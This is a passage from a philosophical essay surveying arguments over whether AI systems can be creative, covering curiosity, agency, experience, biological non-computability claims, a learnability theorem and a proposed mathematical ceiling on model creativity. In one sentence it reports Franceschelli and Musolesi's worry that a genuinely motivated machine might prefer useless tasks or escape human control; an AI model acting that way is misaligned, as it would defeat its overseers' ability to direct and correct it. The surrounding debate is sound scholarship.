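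This principle rules out a program that prints a stored poem, but not one that has to work out its poem. This holds even if the model's settings and random choices determine the poem before the first word appears, because something can be determined without anyone knowing it. Turing made this point about the consequences of known facts.

### The case for curiosity

Brainard uses Gaut's principle to argue for a further condition:

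1. Since a creator can't know everything in advance, she gains some knowledge or understanding by creating.
2. Creating is also an exercise of agency.
3. It would be very surprising if the agency and the knowledge had nothing to do with each other, so a creator must be acting partly in pursuit of knowledge.
4. Being motivated to pursue knowledge is curiosity, so creativity requires curiosity.

The third step is the weak one. Suppose a furniture designer tries twenty shapes for a chair leg, finds a new one that works well and cares only about her fee. She acts intentionally and learns something, but she learns it only to get paid. Brainard could reply that wanting to know which shape will work is already a kind of curiosity. If so, curiosity requires very little, and an agent system that runs an experiment because it needs the result could reasonably be called curious. If curiosity has to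 mean wanting knowledge for its own sake, the designer lacks it and yet seems creative. Psychologists also disagree about how curiosity and creativity are linked. Gabora and Ganesh (2024), in *Ignoring the role of reiterative processing and worldview transformation leads to exaggeration*, think that others have overstated how much curiosity contributes.

Brainard was judging only the language models of summer 2023, and some of her reasons no longer hold. One was that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue". It could not write down intermediate steps and criticise them before answering, whereas an artist judges her own work at every stage. Agent systems do write notes, test drafts and revise them. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that this loop of generating and evaluating closely resembles the creative process that the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1983.

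Another reason was that a model pursues nothing unless someone tells it to. This is still partly true, since an agent chooses many of its own smaller goals but someone else usually sets the main one. Brainard borrows a test for curiosity from the philosopher Lani Watson, under which people who turn down free information about a subject are not curious about it. An agent could pass this test by opening a file that its task did not require. Brainard would probably answer that it doesn't *matter* to the agent what the file contains, the way it matters to the carpenter what she can build. Brainard may be right, but then passing the test is not enough to show curiosity, and it is hard to see what the agent could do to change her mind.

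Brainard's remaining reasons concern responsibility. She asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese, and it praised brie and cheddar in passable verse. A person's writing can show what she values and stands for, but nobody would infer from the sonnet that ChatGPT deeply appreciates cheese. ChatGPT cannot taste cheese, and Brainard compares this to an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf. Wolf thinks that if we learned an eye defect had kept El Greco from seeing that his figures were strangely elongated, we should stop judging him by what we see in the pictures.

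Running a model in a loop does not fix this. But the point is strongest for works about things one has to taste or see, and much weaker for a theorem about prime numbers. The El Greco example also shows that the condition concerns the maker, since the discovery would change what we think of the painter without changing the paintings.

### Doing something creative and being creative

Franceschelli and Musolesi accommodate both sides by distinguishing two kinds of creativity. The *functionalist* kind depends only on the product, and they think agent systems already have some of it. The *ontological* kind depends on how the product came about, who made it and the maker's relations with a society. Agents do better on this second kind than language models alone, because they can evaluate their own work and respond to their surroundings, but Franceschelli and Musolesi find three gaps.

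One practical limit is that agents do not learn continually. An agent can keep notes, but the network that processes them is the same on Friday as it was on Monday. This could affect its creative work. A composer who lost the ability to form lasting memories might still write a good song in an afternoon but would struggle to develop a new style over ten years. Researchers are working on this limit.

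The second gap is that agents have no interest in the task for its own sake. Engineers can partly make up for this, too, by rewarding a system for reaching situations it has rarely met, which makes it explore more widely. Franceschelli and Musolesi regard this as only a synthetic version of real motivation, since people enjoy some tasks and reshape them to enjoy them more. They also doubt that anyone should want real motivation in a machine, because the machine might prefer useless tasks or escape human control.

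The last gap is intentionality. They say an agent's final answer is merely the last output of a probabilistic model, not the result of a personal intention. They trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness, and suggest that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but that *being* creative also requires sentience.

Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that improvements of this sort will ever be enough. The oldest objection to creative computers is that they follow rules strictly. Thomson-Jones replies that people can also create within strict rules, as Georges Perec did when he wrote a novel without the letter *e*. But Thomson-Jones argues that this kind of creativity requires agency, and that the rules of a generative AI system only model certain functions of agency and cannot give the system agency itself.

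Whether Thomson-Jones's conclusion is right depends on what agency is. If agency consists in forming plans, checking them against one's aims and revising them, a good enough computer model of it would be an agent, just as a model of an adding machine does add. If agency requires feelings or a living body, it is more like a hurricane, which a computer can model without producing any rain. In either case, a system that modelled all the relevant functions well enough would write what an agent would have written. The conclusion therefore limits what a machine can be, and would limit what it can produce only if some function of agency could not be modelled.

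### Kelly on Schoenberg and mathematical proof

The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly puts more weight on the audience, arguing in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019) that an innovation counts as creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good. A concert Arnold Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913 ended in a riot, but his way of composing, in which none of the twelve notes predominates, has since spread to film scores and jazz. Kelly thinks people came to value it because they could hear in it a vision of what the modern world should be.

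Kelly admits that a program able to change its own rules could easily write music as strange as Schoenberg's was in its day. But he denies that anyone who knew an algorithm had written it could properly interpret it as a vision of human good. He concludes that a machine cannot change our standards for judging music.

But suppose some anonymous scores arrive in the post, win over audiences and other composers over thirty years, and then turn out to have been written by a program. Kelly could say that everyone had misinterpreted the music. Even so, the standards of those listeners and composers would have changed, and the other composers' works would still exist. His argument shows at most that people ought not to hear machine music as an expression of somebody's vision, which doesn't rule out the music changing how they listen. He allows that our culture may come to call machines creative,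 though he thinks we would denigrate ourselves by doing so.

Goz (2025) similarly claims in *Linguistic Creativity in Artificial Intelligence* that using language creatively requires taking part in a community of speakers as a social agent. An agent system that answers a team's questions all day takes part in one sense, but Goz also requires intentions, which raises the dispute about agency again.

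Kelly offers a separate argument about mathematics, in which a machine announces a proof of an important theorem. If experts can understand the proof, he says, the machine has not massively surpassed us. If they can't, he says it isn't a proof, because proving something means proving it *to* someone.

The first half of this is mistaken, because following a proof is usually much easier than finding it. Students can learn an argument in an afternoon that took mathematicians centuries to discover. If a machine produced a proof every hour that people could follow but would not have found in a thousand years, it would have massively surpassed them. The second half is about what counts as a proof, and resembles De Toffoli and Duede's complaint about the Riemann hypothesis. Kelly concedes that a machine with a clever and checkable solution to a famous problem might count as a creative mathematician.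 He would still rank it below someone like Emmy Noether, who introduced new forms of reasoning and persuaded others of their importance.

### What experience might be needed for

Many people object more simply that machines feel nothing and do not face death. Hofstadter's 1979 list of what a composing program would have to live through included the heartbreak that follows a death. In *Do Computers Ruminate?*, Botz-Bornstein (2023) argues that feeling is an inseparable part of how artists think, though he allows that computers might have feelings one day. Claims like these can mean that an artist needs experience to make the work, to mean something by it or to deserve credit for it. Evidence for one of these claims may not bear on the others.

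If making art requires experience, machines without it will produce worse art, and people can check this by looking at the art. Human artists already rely on a good deal of second-hand experience. Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, and some veterans assumed that he had fought in the Civil War. Crane had presumably been frightened at some time, which a language model may never have been. But the model has learned from the writings of many frightened people, much as the feeling in the music of David Cope's program came from Chopin. A critic can fairly say that somebody had to have the experience first. Machines therefore depend on people, but this prevents them from writing well only about experiences that nobody has put into words and that they can't piece together from what people have written.

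The claim about meaning is harder to dismiss. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whom Langland-Hassan discusses in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, compares finding meaning in AI art to seeing faces in rock formations. However lifelike such a face is, it means nothing because wind and rain formed it without intent. Brainard quotes the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro as saying that stories come down to one person telling another how life feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. If a machine has no feelings, it can't truthfully tell anyone how life feels to it.

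This is a real loss, even though readers could not detect it from the text alone. A forged memoir of a prison camp might match a genuine one word for word, and readers who learned of the forgery would still be right to feel cheated. Brainard mentions a thought experiment by the computer scientist Simon Colton, in which a company's software generates 10,000 symphonies in an hour, each of which experts would call a work of genius if a person had written it. Colton predicts that the classical music world would take little interest. He may be right, but that would not make the symphonies any worse.

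The claim about credit has the least to do with the work itself. In IAI's *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, the philosophers Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul argue that "creative" is a term of praise and that we praise only agents, for what they do intentionally. Snowflakes are intricate and new, but we don't call the water that forms them creative. This argument still allows that a machine could write the best novel of the century, though the machine would not deserve praise for it.

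Mortality adds little to these claims. If Keats had been immortal without knowing it, his odes about death would be just as good, because his belief that he would die shaped them. A machine's owner can also easily make it mortal by scheduling its deletion, but that would make no difference unless the machine cared about being deleted, which brings the question back to experience.

It is also not known that machines must lack experience. The philosopher Tom McClelland said in an interview with Thought Economics that we don't know whether AI could be conscious and don't yet know how to find out. The claims about meaning and credit therefore limit only machines that feel nothing, and nobody can be certain which machines those are.

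### Are the conditions part of creativity or part of a definition?

Pearson and colleagues argue that philosophers adopted the agency condition mainly because of intuitions about how people use the word "creative", and that people now use it differently. They searched Google's collection of digitised books and found that the phrase "creative AI" had become much more common since about 2017. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because an author who writes "there is no such thing as creative AI" also adds to the count. They also cite a survey by Caterina Moruzzi, in which people who credited an artificial system with more agency tended to credit it with more creativity. That suggests people still connect the two ideas, even if creativity does not strictly require agency.

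Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, think that evolution is creative. They point to the horned dinosaurs, whose skulls had a great variety of frills and spikes, and find a counterpart in evolution for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Sexual reproduction combines existing genes, populations explore the possible forms of a body plan, and the arrival of multicellular organisms transformed what was possible, since there are physical limits on how large a single cell can grow. Currie and Turner accept that evolution intends nothing and deserves no praise. They conclude that creativity requires neither intention nor praiseworthiness, and that we lose very little by giving up the link.

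Gaut could reply that this changes the subject from the creativity we admire in people. But a definition can exclude the spilled paint without requiring agency. Pearson and colleagues suggest that creativity is an *ability*, which a maker has only if it could produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. The person who knocked over the paint could not repeat the result, and the oyster's next pearl would be much like its last. A system that produced a series of fine paintings, each different from those before, would qualify whether or not it intended anything. By this standard, a long record of work is much better evidence of creativity than a single success.

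Defenders of an agency condition can still insist on a richer sense of the word, as Brainard openly does. That is reasonable, but we cannot predict from a definition what a machine will fail to make.

A different reply is that people often fail to meet the conditions themselves. Langland-Hassan quotes the songwriter Paul Simon, who says he consciously tries *not* to think about what a song should say, and Neil Young, who stops writing as soon as he notices himself thinking. Langland-Hassan compares such artists to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the harmony is no accident, although the guitar intends nothing. In this comparison, experience has tuned Young much as training has tuned the network.

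These examples show that good ideas can arrive without conscious intention, but not that agency plays no part. Young chooses to sit down and write, recognises when an idea has run out and decides when to start again. The examples count more heavily against the philosopher Amy Kind's suggestion that we may have to wait for machines that can explain how they arrived at their work. Many artists can't do this, and a machine's explanation may be worthless. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to account for a poem it had written in rhyming couplets, it replied that it had chosen to rhyme alternate lines.

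Engineers can build or approximate several of the conditions. Agent systems evaluate their drafts, and rewards for exploration partly substitute for curiosity. Langland-Hassan suspects that current models lack an individual point of view because they have learned from nearly everything at once, and he suggests that training on a small, carefully chosen collection might supply one. If lacking any of these makes a machine's work worse, that is a practical limit, and people will be able to tell from the work whether a new design has removed it. Consciousness is the exception, because nobody knows how to build it or check for it.

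## The claim that only living things can create, 2022 to 2026

Some theorists think computer programs lack something more basic than consciousness, something even a bacterium has when it swims towards sugar and away from poison. The best-known version of this view is in Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Their main target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. But they also conclude that programs can only recombine what people have given them, while people and other organisms can create something truly new.

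### Uses that nobody can list

The argument relies on the idea of an affordance, which is something that surroundings offer to a creature with goals. A step, for example, affords climbing. One of their examples is a screwdriver, which people can use to turn screws, open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Applied to the screwdriver, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what people want, what they can do and what else is around, and these keep changing.
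2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Mechanics sometimes press the tip against a running engine and the handle against an ear, to hear which part is faulty. This works because steel carries sound, which has nothing to do with turning screws.
3. A program can work only with kinds of object, properties and operations that people have fixed before it starts. Everything it does afterwards is deduction within that space.
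4. So a program cannot discover a use that depends on a property outside the space.
5. Organisms do discover such uses, so some of what organisms do is not computable.

The argument works well against planners, which are programs that receive a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If a planner's entry for a screwdriver lists only that it is rigid, narrow and fits screws, the planner will never find the mechanic's use. It could find that use if the programmers added that the shaft is steel, that steel carries sound and that worn parts make a noise. But Roli and colleagues would say that, by adding these facts, the programmers had already put the use into the program.

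### Is a program confined to what it was given?

The third step is the doubtful one. One reply is that a finite rule can generate an endless set, as the rules of grammar do, so nobody needs to write a list. Roli and colleagues accept this, and compare a program to a supply of Lego bricks, which could yield unlimited structures if the bricks never ran out. But someone who also has sticky tape and a cutter can join the bricks in ways their studs don't allow and cut them into any shape, so nobody can say in advance what the parts are.

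How much a fixed space confines a program depends on the basic elements that make up the space. A program that prints every possible string of letters will eventually print every use of a screwdriver that anyone could describe in English, including the ones that need tape and a cutter. The program is useless because almost everything it prints is gibberish, but the example shows that the difficulty lies in picking out the uses that would work.

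The three make a similar point, that people can switch between ways of seeing a problem, with a riddle that looks like a puzzle in algebra. The solution is to count the closed loops in the shapes of the digits, so that 8 counts as two and 6 as one. A program that treats digits only as numbers could not solve it, but one that receives a picture of the page could, even if nobody had given it a category for loops. This is because a loop is a pattern of light and dark dots, and training a neural network can produce detectors for patterns its programmers never named.

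A language model can also pick out some of the uses of an object. If someone asks how to find a noisy engine part with the contents of a kitchen drawer, a model might suggest holding a wooden spoon to the ear, although no programmer has listed the uses of spoons. Its training data may include an account of a mechanic who did this, but the model can also combine information about wood, sound and engines from different texts.

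Roli and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They say that a trained network's space is still implicitly fixed by its design and training, and that people choose the score the training maximises. They would probably add that the spoon only rearranges human knowledge. But if "implicitly fixed" covers everything a trained network might ever produce, an output can be implicitly fixed and still be new, just as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was new although it was implicit in the axioms.

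The objection is stronger for properties that nobody has written about, which a model can't learn from text. A robot might discover them by acting in the world. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that must open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot may hit the block and find that the block is hard and sharp, but the coconut is still closed, so the robot can't tell that it has made progress. If the solution takes several such steps, they say, the robot can find it only by luck.

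This is true of random search, but a robot that can predict the results of its actions need not search at random. Even blind variation sometimes succeeds, as it did with the evolved circuit that turned into a radio. Bacteria also acquire new abilities through random mutation and selection, and Roli and colleagues say even bacteria must be able to exploit new opportunities. They would probably answer that a bacterium does so for its own ends, while people chose the circuit's goal. If so, the argument from unlisted uses depends on a further claim about where goals come from.

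Simulated evolution also provides some evidence for the claim. In programs such as Avida, small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some have become parasites on others, but the complexity of these populations has always levelled off. This fits the claim, though complexity could also have levelled off because the simulated worlds were tiny compared with the Earth.

### Jaeger's three differences

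Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only organisms have goals of their own. He sees three basic differences between organisms and algorithms.

**Self-manufacture.** A living cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, which form the membrane that keeps the cell's interior stable, and the proteins fold properly only in that regulated interior. If this activity stops, the cell falls apart. Jaeger thinks this gives the cell a goal that nobody assigned to it, to stay alive, and makes some things good or bad for it. A program does not have to work to keep existing, since people can store, erase and reload it, and its goals ultimately come from them.

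**Embodiment.** Engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such division, because its genes encode the enzymes that read them.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can completely capture an organism's ability to work out what matters. An algorithm exists in a "small world", where every problem is well defined. Chess is a small world, despite its enormous number of positions. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what is relevant before they can solve any problem.

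Self-manufacture and embodiment do distinguish cells from today's computers, but neither implies a limit on what a computer can write. The claim about large worlds is more relevant to creative work, because artists and scientists often have to decide what the problem is, but it has held up worst. In 2023 Jaeger wrote that "there are no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct", but language models now explain puns and make up new ones. They also respond sensibly to vague requests, such as "make this speech less pompous". Jaeger could reply that the models get their sense of what matters from human text and prompts. That may be so, but he would then be conceding that they can handle such problems.

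In the podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Jaeger says that judgement and creativity are not computational. He also says that every model of a living thing is incomplete, because the organism can always do something the modeller left out, and the modeller then has to extend the model. Roli and colleagues also grant that a modeller can always do this. If so, some program could do any one thing that an organism does, but Roli and colleagues deny that a single program could do everything an organism might do. Lucas reached a similar conclusion from Gödel's theorem, and neither argument identifies a poem or theory that machines could not produce.

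### Three meanings of "non-computable"

Rubin, Roli and colleagues restated the biological view more cautiously in *Genealogies of organizational closure* (August 2026). "Organizational closure" is their term for the circular way in which living things keep producing the conditions of their own existence. They accept that agent systems have loops of a sort, but call them engineered approximations of closure, because an agent does not make the hardware it runs on, supply its own energy or set its own objectives.

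They distinguish three things that people may mean when they call a living system non-computable:

- no algorithm could generate its behaviour;
- no finite formal system could describe it completely;
- a computer model might predict its behaviour but would leave its meaning or autonomy unexplained.

Only the first would prevent a computer from producing what the organism produces. Rubin and colleagues say that by "non-computable" they do not mean that simulation is impossible, so their thesis is closest to the third.

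Rubin and colleagues also defend the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed that no computer model can fully represent an organism. Critics had answered Rosen with a computable model of closure. Rubin and colleagues reply that this model counts as computable only if a computation may run forever, and that Rosen was right if every computation has to finish. But it's strange to require a computation to finish. An operating system has no final answer to reach and runs until someone turns it off. Rubin and colleagues themselves describe life as a process that keeps running.

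### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from mathematics instead of biology. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
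2. The brain is a complex system. What it does next depends on a long history, and averaging over past behaviour loses information.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.
4. So a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare such a machine to a perpetual motion machine. They say approximate models would not work either, because their errors grow exponentially. For instance, if an error of one part in a billion doubles every second, after 30 seconds it is as large as the quantity being measured.

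Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that nobody can build such a model with the mathematics we have. Showing that something is logically impossible takes a proof, like Turing's that some tasks are not computable. They offer no such proof, and they often limit their claims to "existing" mathematics. They do say that the advance needed would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled it out. Rapaport points out that two great physicists can be wrong about what their successors will discover. If he is right, and I see no gap in his reply, the limit is practical.

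He also doubts that a machine needs a perfect model of the world, since people get by with imperfect ones. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Language models, which do not emulate brains, have since strengthened this point. Landgrebe and Smith had said that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport notes that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he denies that it understands what it says.

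Errors that grow exponentially are a problem for prediction, but creative work doesn't require prediction. A weather simulation soon diverges from the actual weather but can still produce realistic storms. An emulated novelist would also soon diverge from the original but, like the emulated chemist, would only need to match the quality of the original's ideas.

### If an emulated novelist wrote a good novel

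Suppose engineers emulated a novelist's brain on an ordinary digital computer, and the emulation wrote a good and original novel. Landgrebe and Smith would have to give up their claim that nobody can model a brain well enough, or say that writing a good novel takes less than human-level intelligence. The second option would be awkward for them, because they hold that mastering language is sufficient for AGI.

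Roli and colleagues could say that the novel only combined elements already in the program, but those elements would be simulated neurons or molecules, and the human novelist's books came from interactions between real ones. They could also say that the emulation was a mimic without any goals. They answer the objection that nobody could tell a good enough mimic from a true agent by saying that their account explains more about organisms, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to prefer their account of biology, but it doesn't suggest that the emulation would write a worse novel.

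Rubin and colleagues could accept the novel, since they grant that computers can simulate living things in some respects. They would say the emulation still lacked autonomy and could not make sense of things for itself.

Jaeger is the most likely to predict that there would be no novel. In *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026, he criticises a thought experiment in which someone replaces a person's neurons one by one with devices that do the same job. Chalmers and others have used it to argue that the person's mind would survive. Jaeger objects that nobody can list everything a neuron does. Besides sending electrical pulses, it responds to hormones, interacts with other kinds of cell and maintains itself, and its behaviour depends on its history. So nobody could be sure that a device did everything that mattered.

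This is a good objection to a device that copies only the pulses, but a weaker one to an emulation that simulates the underlying physics. People can copy something without knowing what its parts do. For example, they can photocopy a letter in a language they can't read. If a simulation tracked the relevant molecules in enough detail, the neuron's unexpected behaviour would appear even if no one had listed it.

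Jaeger would answer that the laws of physics constrain living things but do not determine what they do, because so much depends on history and context. But a simulation can include history and context by starting from the brain's present state and surroundings. If some physical outcomes are random, the program can use random numbers. To rule out the emulation, he would need to claim that something other than physics affects the molecules, or propose, as Penrose does, that some physics cannot be computed.

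Jaeger thinks experiments should settle whether neurons can be replaced, and he challenges his opponents to try it. In the Brain Inspired interview, he says he is "pretty sure" that the replacement would fail at some point. If an emulation wrote a good novel, that would be evidence against his view, although he could still expect the emulation to fail later at something else.

### Artificial cells and self-repairing robots

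The limit these biologists propose applies to digital computers but not to every artefact. Roli and colleagues suggest that robots built from living cells might escape their argument, and Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Rubin and colleagues hope that work on synthetic cells will show how closure can begin. An artificial cell that made and maintained itself would meet their conditions even if people had built the first one.

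Landgrebe and Smith go further and deny that people can engineer life at all, because every working part of an organism is itself a complex system. Rapaport again replies that engineers may not need a complete model.

Robots are a harder case. A robot that replaces its worn arm with a spare is not manufacturing itself, because someone else made the spare. A colony of robots might be manufacturing itself if it mined its own materials, made its own chips and rebuilt every part of itself, including the machines that make the parts, and if it would fall apart when it stopped working. Jaeger does not rule out self-maintaining devices, though he says they would need a radically different design and are nowhere in sight.

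The colony would manufacture itself, but ordinary programs could still control it. Either it could find new uses for screwdrivers, which would show that running an algorithm doesn't prevent a system from doing so, or it couldn't, which would show that self-manufacture isn't enough to give a system that ability. Jaeger could say that the colony fails his condition of embodiment because its chips still keep software and hardware apart, but he would then need to explain why that separation would affect what the colony can invent.

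Self-manufacture also probably doesn't explain much about human creativity. The need to stay alive may be why animals first came to care about anything, but it can't explain why one novelist writes better than another, since both have that need.

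## Claims of a mathematical ceiling on trained models, 2024 to 2026

The biologists' arguments were about every possible program. Since 2024, other researchers have looked for a narrower limit on machines that learn from examples of what people do, which is largely how most of today's AI models learn. Neither a theorem published in 2024 nor a formula published in 2025 puts a ceiling on such machines, though both seem to. But other mathematical work has found limits on particular ways of training or designing a model.

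### A theorem about learning to act like people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and so that some program could behave as people do. They deny that anyone could find that program by training. In Guerzhoy's classification, this is a claim that human-like behaviour is unlearnable.

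In a thought experiment, an engineer named Dr Ingenia works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that acts like a person slightly more often than chance.

To make this exact, let *s* be a situation described in *n* bits, B the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours a person might show in *s*. A program that acted at random would get it right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program A has to satisfy

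Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(*n*).

The margin ε may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, if only one of two possible behaviours is human-like, chance is 50 per cent, so with 100-bit situations and a margin of 1/*n*, a program that was right 51 per cent of the time would pass. The learning method is also allowed to fail on most of its runs.

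Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this in a feasible time. Their proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance and goes roughly like this:

1. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.
2. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that no fast method can always tell which is true, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.
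3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. We could repeat this several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. If the best program beat guessing, the first possibility would be true, and otherwise the second. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

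They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may impress people in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They conclude the same about single abilities such as language and problem-solving, so the claim would presumably cover creative work too.

### The same proof would rule out image recognition

The trouble is in step 3, where the learning method receives examples that have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the puzzle's examples can come from any source a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn well from human behaviour and still fail on some of those sources. The theorem therefore shows only that no feasible method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

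Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing "acts like a person" with "recognises the objects in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof still works, because it uses no facts about people. But neural networks learned to recognise ImageNet's objects in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is trivially easy.

A family of problems can be hard even though many of its members are easy. Nobody knows a fast way to factorise every 600-digit number, but anyone can factorise a 1 followed by 599 zeros. To reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They would need a mathematical description of human behaviour to do that, and nobody has one.

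The theorem does describe a limit on all learners, including children, who learn to talk despite it. Suppose a hidden rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight possible strings of three bits, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. Two rules still fit, one assigning yes to the last string and the other no. If all rules are equally likely, no learner can do better than guess. Learners do better in practice because they build in assumptions about which rules are likely, and these are often right. The networks that learned ImageNet, for example, treat nearby pixels as related and look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture. Ingenia may build in any assumptions, but the theorem requires the method to work for every source of examples, and no set of assumptions suits them all.

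Someone might defend the theorem by saying that human behaviour includes nearly everything, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Some algorithms, such as those websites use to scramble passwords, give results nobody can predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples include the person's written working, a machine may be able to learn the steps. If the examples omit the working, the task becomes unnatural. For example, nobody can learn to predict the encrypted messages of someone who uses a secret random key as long as the message, and failing to do so does not show a lack of intelligence.

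Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like behaviour *is* learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fall short of even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe. If the possible behaviours are all the replies of 100 characters, almost all of them are gibberish, and a random choice would almost never make sense. A language model that gave a human-like reply only one time in ten would therefore beat chance by a huge margin. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that models will fail once situations become long enough, but the theorem does not give that length.

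The theorem is about imitating people, which a creative machine may not need to do. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go without human games. A program would fail Ingenia's test if it wrote beautiful music unlike anything a person would write.

Van Rooij and colleagues might say that people can learn from examples only because they are born with the right assumptions, and that engineers have no feasible way to find those assumptions. The argument about evolution that Guerzhoy added in 2026 is relevant because evolution is a physical process and it did find them. Its success may have been exponentially unlikely. We would see that success however rare it was, since planets where it never happened have nobody on them to notice. If it was that unlikely, engineers could not expect to repeat evolution's search, but they could start from its results by studying the brains it produced and training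 machines on what people have written.

### Cropley's ceiling of 0.25

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains an argument that David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, makes about language models in particular. Cropley starts from the standard definition, which requires a creative product to be both effective and original. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is very probable, so it fits well but is unsurprising, while "growling cloud" is very improbable, so it is surprising but makes no sense.

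Cropley infers that, for a language model, novelty falls as effectiveness rises. He treats creativity C as effectiveness E multiplied by novelty N, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets N equal to 1 − E. This gives

C = E × (1 − E) = ¼ − (E − ½)².

A square is never negative, so C can't be more than ¼, and it reaches ¼ only when E is ½. If "mat" has an effectiveness of 0.9, it scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A word with an effectiveness of 0.01 scores about 0.01.

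Cropley compares the maximum with a psychological scale that runs from personal insights through everyday amateur creativity and professional creativity to the creativity of legendary figures. *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, a preprint of his paper, places the ceiling at the boundary between amateur and professional work. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), he describes the cap as "the level of an average human", which is a different claim, since the average person is not close to a professional level. He adds that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective but that a language model never will. He thinks expert-level creativity would need a new design that can generate ideas "not tied to past statistical patterns".

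### Trying the formula on whole works

The ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that novelty equals 1 − E. Any two fractions that add up to one multiply to at most a quarter, whatever they measure. Dolan notes that the assumption simplifies ideas from information theory, which usually measures surprise with a logarithm. If we took E to be a word's probability and measured novelty with a logarithm, the highest-scoring word would have a probability of about 0.37 instead of 0.5, and novelty would have no upper limit. So we need a reason to think Cropley's definition is the right one.

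A word's probability probably isn't a measure of its effectiveness, because it reflects roughly how often the word would appear in that place, not how well it works there. Suppose a model gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.02 after "The cat sat on the". In a story about a novelist who can't finish a chapter, "keyboard" might be much better than "mat". But if we use its probability as its effectiveness, the formula gives it a score of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02.

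The formula does even worse with longer works. Suppose a model writes a short proof by making twenty choices, each time picking an option with a probability of 0.5. Each choice gets the maximum score of 0.25, but the probability of the whole sequence is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If we treat this probability as the proof's effectiveness, the proof scores about 0.000001. Yet the proof may be fully correct, and so may all the other million or so versions. If it is correct, its effectiveness is 1, and by Cropley's own idea of novelty it is almost as novel as possible.

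A text can be improbable even if every token in it was a likely choice. If a model writes 1,000 tokens and gives each one it picks a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting exactly that text is less than one in 10⁴⁵. An improbable text can still be dull. Twenty choices between "so" and "therefore" make a proof unusual only in its wording. The calculation shows that a model's output can be both improbable and correct, but we have to read the output to find out whether it contains a new idea.

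Another problem is that Cropley measures novelty by how improbable an output is under the model, whereas a creative idea has to be new to its maker or to history. A model that has generated most of a new proof may give the correct next line a probability close to 1. The formula would then assign that line almost no novelty, even if nobody had ever written it.

The same ceiling applies to human writers. A language model can assign a probability to each word of *Hamlet*, given the words before it. Whatever the probabilities are, no word can score above 0.25, so Shakespeare would not get past the border of professional work either. Cropley could reply that a person's words can be effective without being probable. That is true, but he is supposed to be judging the product. With this exception, the formula would cap a model's sentence but not the same sentence written by a person.

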